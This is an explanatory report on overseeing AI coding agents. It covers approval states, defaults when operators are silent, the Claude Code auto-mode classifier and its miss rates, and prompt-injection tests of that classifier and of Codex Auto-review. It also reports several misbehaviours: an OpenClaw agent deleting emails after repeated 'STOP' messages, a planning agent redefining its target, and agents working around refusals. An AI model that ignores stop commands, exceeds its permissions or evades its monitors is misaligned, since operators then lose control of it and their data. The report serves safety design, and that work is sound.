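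In the same week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students, and receive feedback on their own comments. Tutors liked choosing what to review, and some saved difficult cases to discuss with colleagues. Several also wanted to group similar conversations and comment on them all at once. Tutors still felt that the work might be pointless, and their average rating of how tolerable it was fell slightly towards the end of term, when their other work was increasing.

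A sample of eight tutors is too small to show which feature helped, and Faas and colleagues did not test whether any feature led to better reviews. Coding also differs from tutoring because an operator can usually see whether a correction worked. Still, the tutors' complaints suggest some simple improvements to a report. The operator can write down what counts as done before a session starts, so they don't have to invent a standard while reading the report. The report can group 40 identical file conversions into one item and separately list the two that needed different treatment. When the agent has acted on an earlier correction, the report can identify the correction and link to the result.

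Corrections also create more reading. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt they had to review everything again after each round of corrections, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others. A second report on the slow page should therefore cover only what has changed since the version the operator last read, and list any change outside the requested correction.

### "Finished" and "accepted"

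When the slow-page session finishes at 10:09, nobody but the agent has judged its work. By noon, software may have run the tests, and the operator may have read the report without opening the code. A board that shows "done" throughout makes these situations look the same. Three labels keep them apart:

| Label | Who sets it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | The agent | The agent has stopped and considers the task complete |
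| Checked | Testing software | This version passed the tests listed |
| Accepted | The operator | The operator has judged this version good enough to use |

The draft by Gosmar and colleagues has no state to show that the operator has accepted the work. It defines a completed task as one that has finished successfully, does not allow it to change state again, and recommends removing it from the live view after a while. A board that followed these rules could drop the slow page before the operator had looked at the work. The draft does allow custom states, so a session could report that it is awaiting review and change to completed only once the operator accepts the result.

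ParallelPilot handles this better by moving a task to "Done" only when the developer confirms it and making dependent tasks wait until then. This prevents a second session from building on a mistake in the first, but an absent operator can hold up a whole chain of tasks. For work that is easy to undo, the next session could start anyway, with a note on the board that it builds on code the operator has not accepted.

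Clicking a confirmation button doesn't prove that someone checked the work. Developers in the experiment could confirm a ticket without reviewing the code, and an operator facing ten green cards may do the same. The board should therefore never mark work as accepted just because the operator opened a report or a day passed. Acceptance should also apply to only one version. If the slow-page session changes its code after the operator has accepted it, the card should return to "finished" and show the new lines.

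## What should happen when nobody answers?

Reports and notifications help only once the operator reads them. The operator may be in a meeting for ten minutes or asleep for eight hours, and a session with an open question has no way to detect which. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what the session should do until an answer arrives.

### Five choices for a session without an answer

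A session can wait, do other work, take a default that the operator can reverse, pass the request on, or stop. The estimates below again assume that ten minutes of agent work are worth one minute of the operator's time.

| Choice | Operator away for ten minutes | Operator away for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 operator-minute | 48 operator-minutes |
| Do other work | Nothing, if there is enough of it | 45 operator-minutes, if the other work lasts half an hour |
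| Take a reversible default | Up to ten minutes of agent work to undo | Up to eight hours of agent work to check and perhaps undo |
| Pass it to a colleague | More than waiting, because the colleague loses time too | Often less than waiting, if the colleague knows the work |
| Pass it to an automated reviewer | Seconds, plus the risk of a wrong verdict | The same |
| Stop | 1 operator-minute, plus the time to restart | 48 operator-minutes and a restart, but no further spending |

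An agent that waits for approval is simple to build. Chat SDK's *Approvals* describes a message with Approve and Deny buttons that pauses a program for seconds or days, and the pause survives restarts. But the facts can change during a long wait. If the payment session asks at midnight to replace a file and the operator approves at eight, a colleague may have edited that file at seven. The session should check that an old approval still applies before acting on it.

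Whether a session should guess or wait depends on how long the operator will be away. For the refund question, guessing had an expected loss of 24 operator-minutes, and waiting loses less than that if the operator returns within four hours. The true break-even point is probably later, because a wrong guess does more harm as the session builds on it. Operators can help by telling sessions when to expect an answer. A session that guesses should save its work just beforehand so that the operator can return to that point in one step.

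Defaults can take a project far from its instructions. In *TheBotCompany*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on four software projects for 142 hours in total, with no human guidance after the initial instructions. One team had to write a program that converted documents into PDF files identical to those an existing program produced. At the 29th of 95 milestones, the planning agent decided that an exact match was impossible and changed the target to visual similarity. The team reached 99.21% similarity after 63 hours, at a cost of $700.

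Lyu and colleagues present the new target as a success, and it may have been the only sensible one. But an operator who needed identical files would have paid for 66 more milestones of the wrong work. The researchers' system limits such losses by capping spending in any 24-hour period. Users can also file corrections at any time, and the planning agent reads them before it sets the next milestone, so no agent has to wait for a reply.

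Overnight work is safest when the agent can measure its own progress. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10pm and found three proposed code changes in the morning. His team uses such agents to improve scores on an existing set of tests. Fixing the slow page would suit this arrangement because the session can time the page as it loads, but the login session can't find out by measurement which repair the operator would prefer.

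### Why silence is not consent

An agent asks for approval because it should not decide alone, and it still should not when nobody answers. The operator may be asleep, the phone may be off, or the message may never have arrived, and each is about as likely for a bad request as for a good one. Even eight hours of silence is therefore no evidence of what the operator wants. If 97% of all requests deserve approval, so do about 97% of the unanswered ones.

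When nobody answers, the agent may reasonably go ahead based on the original odds if the operator can reverse the action, but otherwise it should treat silence as a refusal. By the earlier figures, deleting the payment records without an answer has an expected loss of 100 operator-minutes. Leaving them alone avoids that loss, and the operator can still delete them in the morning.

Treating silence as a refusal also prevents an obvious attack. If silence counted as approval, someone who hid malicious instructions in a web page could get them approved by having the agent ask while the operator was asleep.

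OpenClaw is an agent that handles e-mail, calendars and other personal tasks. According to its *Exec approvals*, a request that nobody answers in time counts as denied. OpenClaw also blocks the action by default if no screen is available to show the request, though users can change this setting.

Claude Code has a similar rule for commands that would delete critical folders, such as the user's home folder. In auto mode, the terminal shows a two-minute countdown, and if nobody responds, Claude Code denies the command and continues with other work. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three unanswered requests, Claude Code denies further ones immediately until the user sends a new message. Anthropic warns that this check can miss deletions, so it doesn't replace limits enforced by the operating system.

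A stricter setting, dontAsk, refuses every action that would otherwise need approval, so the session never waits. It suits automated jobs whose permissions the operator can list in advance. If the list omits permissions the job needs, the agent may spend the night working around refusals.

Refusing to act can also do harm. If the payment session's last change has stopped customers from paying, waiting eight hours could be worse than a hasty repair. Silence still isn't consent, so the operator should give narrow permission before leaving, for example by allowing the session to undo its own last change if payments fail.

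### Passing the request to a colleague

A colleague can supply knowledge and judgement that software lacks, but also has their own work to do. Suppose the colleague loses five minutes to the interruption and spends ten more understanding and answering the request. Those 15 minutes are worth two and a half hours of agent work. A request that can wait without harm should therefore go to a colleague only if the operator is likely to be away for more than two and a half hours. A request about failed payments should go immediately, because waiting could do harm.

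The colleague also needs the authority to decide. Someone who knows the login code well may not be allowed to approve a change that signs every customer out. The operator should name a deputy for each kind of decision before leaving, because a request sent to a whole team can go unanswered if everyone expects someone else to handle it.

At Nuro, the same engineer built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. He abandoned it when Claude Code's auto mode became available.

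### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a decision by a classifier. According to Anthropic, each action goes through these steps, with a few exceptions:

1. Claude Code applies the operator's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a question.
2. It approves actions that only read information and edits to files in the project folder, except for certain protected files.
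3. The classifier judges almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. This prevents an agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier also doesn't receive the files and web pages that the agent reads, so malicious text in them cannot influence it directly. But the classifier may then be unable to tell whether the agent looked up or made up the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

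For the four coding sessions, the default rules would work roughly like this:

| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Edit the login code | Allow |
| Install a library that the project already lists as a requirement | Allow |
| Send finished code to the project's shared repository | Allow, unless it contains secrets or breaks another rule |
| Update the structure of the live payment database | Block |
| Permanently destroy files that existed before the session | Block |
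| Disable a failing test that protects the login system | Block |
| Merge a proposed change that no person has approved | Block |

The third row may surprise operators who want to see code before it reaches colleagues. Those operators can add a rule that requires the agent to ask first.

A user can also clear some blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, force-pushing can overwrite a project's shared history, so a user who says "you can force-push" must also name the branch.

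The classifier fails most often when judging consent. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave it 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Anthropic has since changed the default classifier model, so these rates may be out of date.

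### When auto mode still needs the operator

Most blocks do not stop a session, but the operator gets a notification and can find the action in a list of recent blocks. At Gusto, a software company that Vorwerck describes, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. At that rate, four independent sessions would have a 34% chance of including at least one with a block.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses until the operator approves the action Claude Code asks about. Users cannot change these limits. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from the earlier test, a session would make about 5,000 tool calls before false alarms alone caused 20 blocks. Three blocks in a row are more likely to share a cause, such as a company server that nobody has configured as trusted.

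A session that reaches the limit of three blocked actions at eleven at night could sit idle until morning, waiting for a person to respond. Runs without a screen are handled differently because there is nobody to prompt. Anthropic originally ended these runs at the limit, but according to its current documentation, the blocked action now fails and the agent keeps working. This preserves a night's progress, but the run no longer stops at the point where a person would have checked on an agent that kept attempting forbidden actions.

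Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. An operator who wants to choose the login repair should therefore tell the agent to ask first.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic analysed flagged sessions in May and June 2026 and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session's harm from 0 to 10 and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a grade of 7 or more, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval also had the higher rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

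These percentages do not measure how often each mode leads to harm, because they exclude sessions that the safety systems did not flag. Suppose 60 of every 10,000 sessions contained serious harm in both modes, and the systems flagged all 60. If they flagged 950 manual sessions in total and 2,500 auto-mode sessions, the harmful sessions would make up 6.3% and 2.4% of those flagged, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. The true difference could also be larger than the published one. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

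Users also chose the mode themselves. One engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review works better. The model that graded the sessions may have misunderstood what a user wanted, which is the mistake the classifier tends to make.

The comparison is therefore consistent with auto mode preventing harm but does not establish it. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence because both reviewers judged the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

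### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. It also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so Anthropic had not simply tuned it to known examples.

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions in web pages and other material could make agents cause harm. The test included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has a comparable function called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs tested each setting ten times on each of 72 scenarios.

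| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three recent models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The perfect score is weak evidence for Anthropic's classifier, since the models resisted nearly every attack without it. There were more attacks for Auto-review to stop, and attacks succeeded about 70% less often with it than without it. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

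Neither test is fully independent, because Anthropic worked with Apollo and paid Trajectory Labs. Both tests also used deliberate attacks, but the more likely problem in an operator's sessions is probably an agent misjudging what it is allowed to do.

### Approving an action from a phone

An operator who can reply from a phone needs fewer defaults for unanswered questions. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* describes how to continue a Claude Code session running on another computer. The phone can receive an alert when a long task finishes or the agent needs a decision, and users can request other alerts, such as one when the tests finish. Anthropic notes that some commands still work only in the terminal.

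OpenAI added Codex to the ChatGPT phone app in May 2026. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) presents the app as a way to answer Codex's questions and approve its next steps while away. The phone receives screenshots, changed lines of code, terminal output and test results, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI*. Users can also start new tasks and switch models from the phone.

OpenClaw can forward permission requests to a chat app such as Matrix. According to OpenClaw, a Matrix user can respond with a single emoji to allow an action once, allow it always or deny it. Allowing it always is risky on a phone, because one tap creates a permanent rule that will apply long after the operator has forgotten the request.

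In NemoClaw, NVIDIA's system for running OpenClaw in a restricted environment, operators can send the agent tasks through the chat app Telegram, but they approve blocked network requests in a separate terminal program (NVIDIA, *Which Agent Stack Lets Operators Approve or Deny OpenClaw Network Requests*, 2026). Using two programs is less convenient, but it makes a hurried approval less likely.

A phone screen may have room for a permission request but not for the evidence needed to judge it. OpenClaw's approval window shows the command, the folder, the agent, the program to be run and some details of the computer and its rules. An operator asked to approve deleting payment records would also need to know which records the command selects, whether a backup exists and who still uses the records. Codex can send more of this evidence, but the operator still has to read it. At the reading speeds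 Long and colleagues cite, a 600-line change takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so an operator who approves one while queuing in a shop has not read it properly.

One developer who uses Claude Code from a phone leaves line-by-line review for a larger screen, and writes at mejba.me that pretending a phone is adequate for it leads to careless approvals. He found the number of permission requests a bigger problem than the size of the screen. This is one person's experience, but it supports limiting phone use to answering questions, refusing actions and approving ones that are easy to undo. Irreversible actions can wait until the operator is back at a desk, since the default in the meantime is refusal.

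### Stopping an agent from a phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, could not use her phone to stop an agent that had begun clearing her inbox. She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she had to run to the computer hosting the agent. Krebs on Security (2026) gives the same account, and both rely on Yue's posts on X, which included screenshots of the conversation.

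Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which a Meta AI safety researcher wrote "Do not do that" to her OpenClaw agent at 6:01pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. By the time she shut down its processes on the computer, it had deleted or archived hundreds of e-mails, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

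Yue knew what was happening, so another notification would not have helped. The extent of the damage in such a case is roughly:

damage = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

A notification can help the operator notice a problem sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time they need to reach the computer. If an agent deletes 100 e-mails a minute and the operator is four minutes away, the agent will delete 400 before the operator can stop it, even if the alert arrives immediately. Limiting the agent to ten deletions a minute would reduce that to 40.

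Yue blamed compaction, in which software shortens an agent's history when it grows too long. Her instruction to wait had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost. The agent later wrote the rule into its memory file. That may help, but the model still has to read the rule and follow it. Anthropic warns that limits stated in a Claude Code conversation can disappear in the same way, and recommends blocking the action with a rule in the settings.

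A stop button needs the same independence from the model. It should end the agent's processes or withdraw its access to the inbox without waiting for the agent to act on a message. Lyu and colleagues' web dashboard can halt every agent with one command, although they designed it for projects that keep repeating work without making progress. The operator also needs confirmation that the agent has stopped, because a phone with a poor connection may show a command as sent even if it never arrived. Before leaving four sessions to run overnight, the operator can start a harmless task, stop it from the phone, and check on the computer that nothing is still running.
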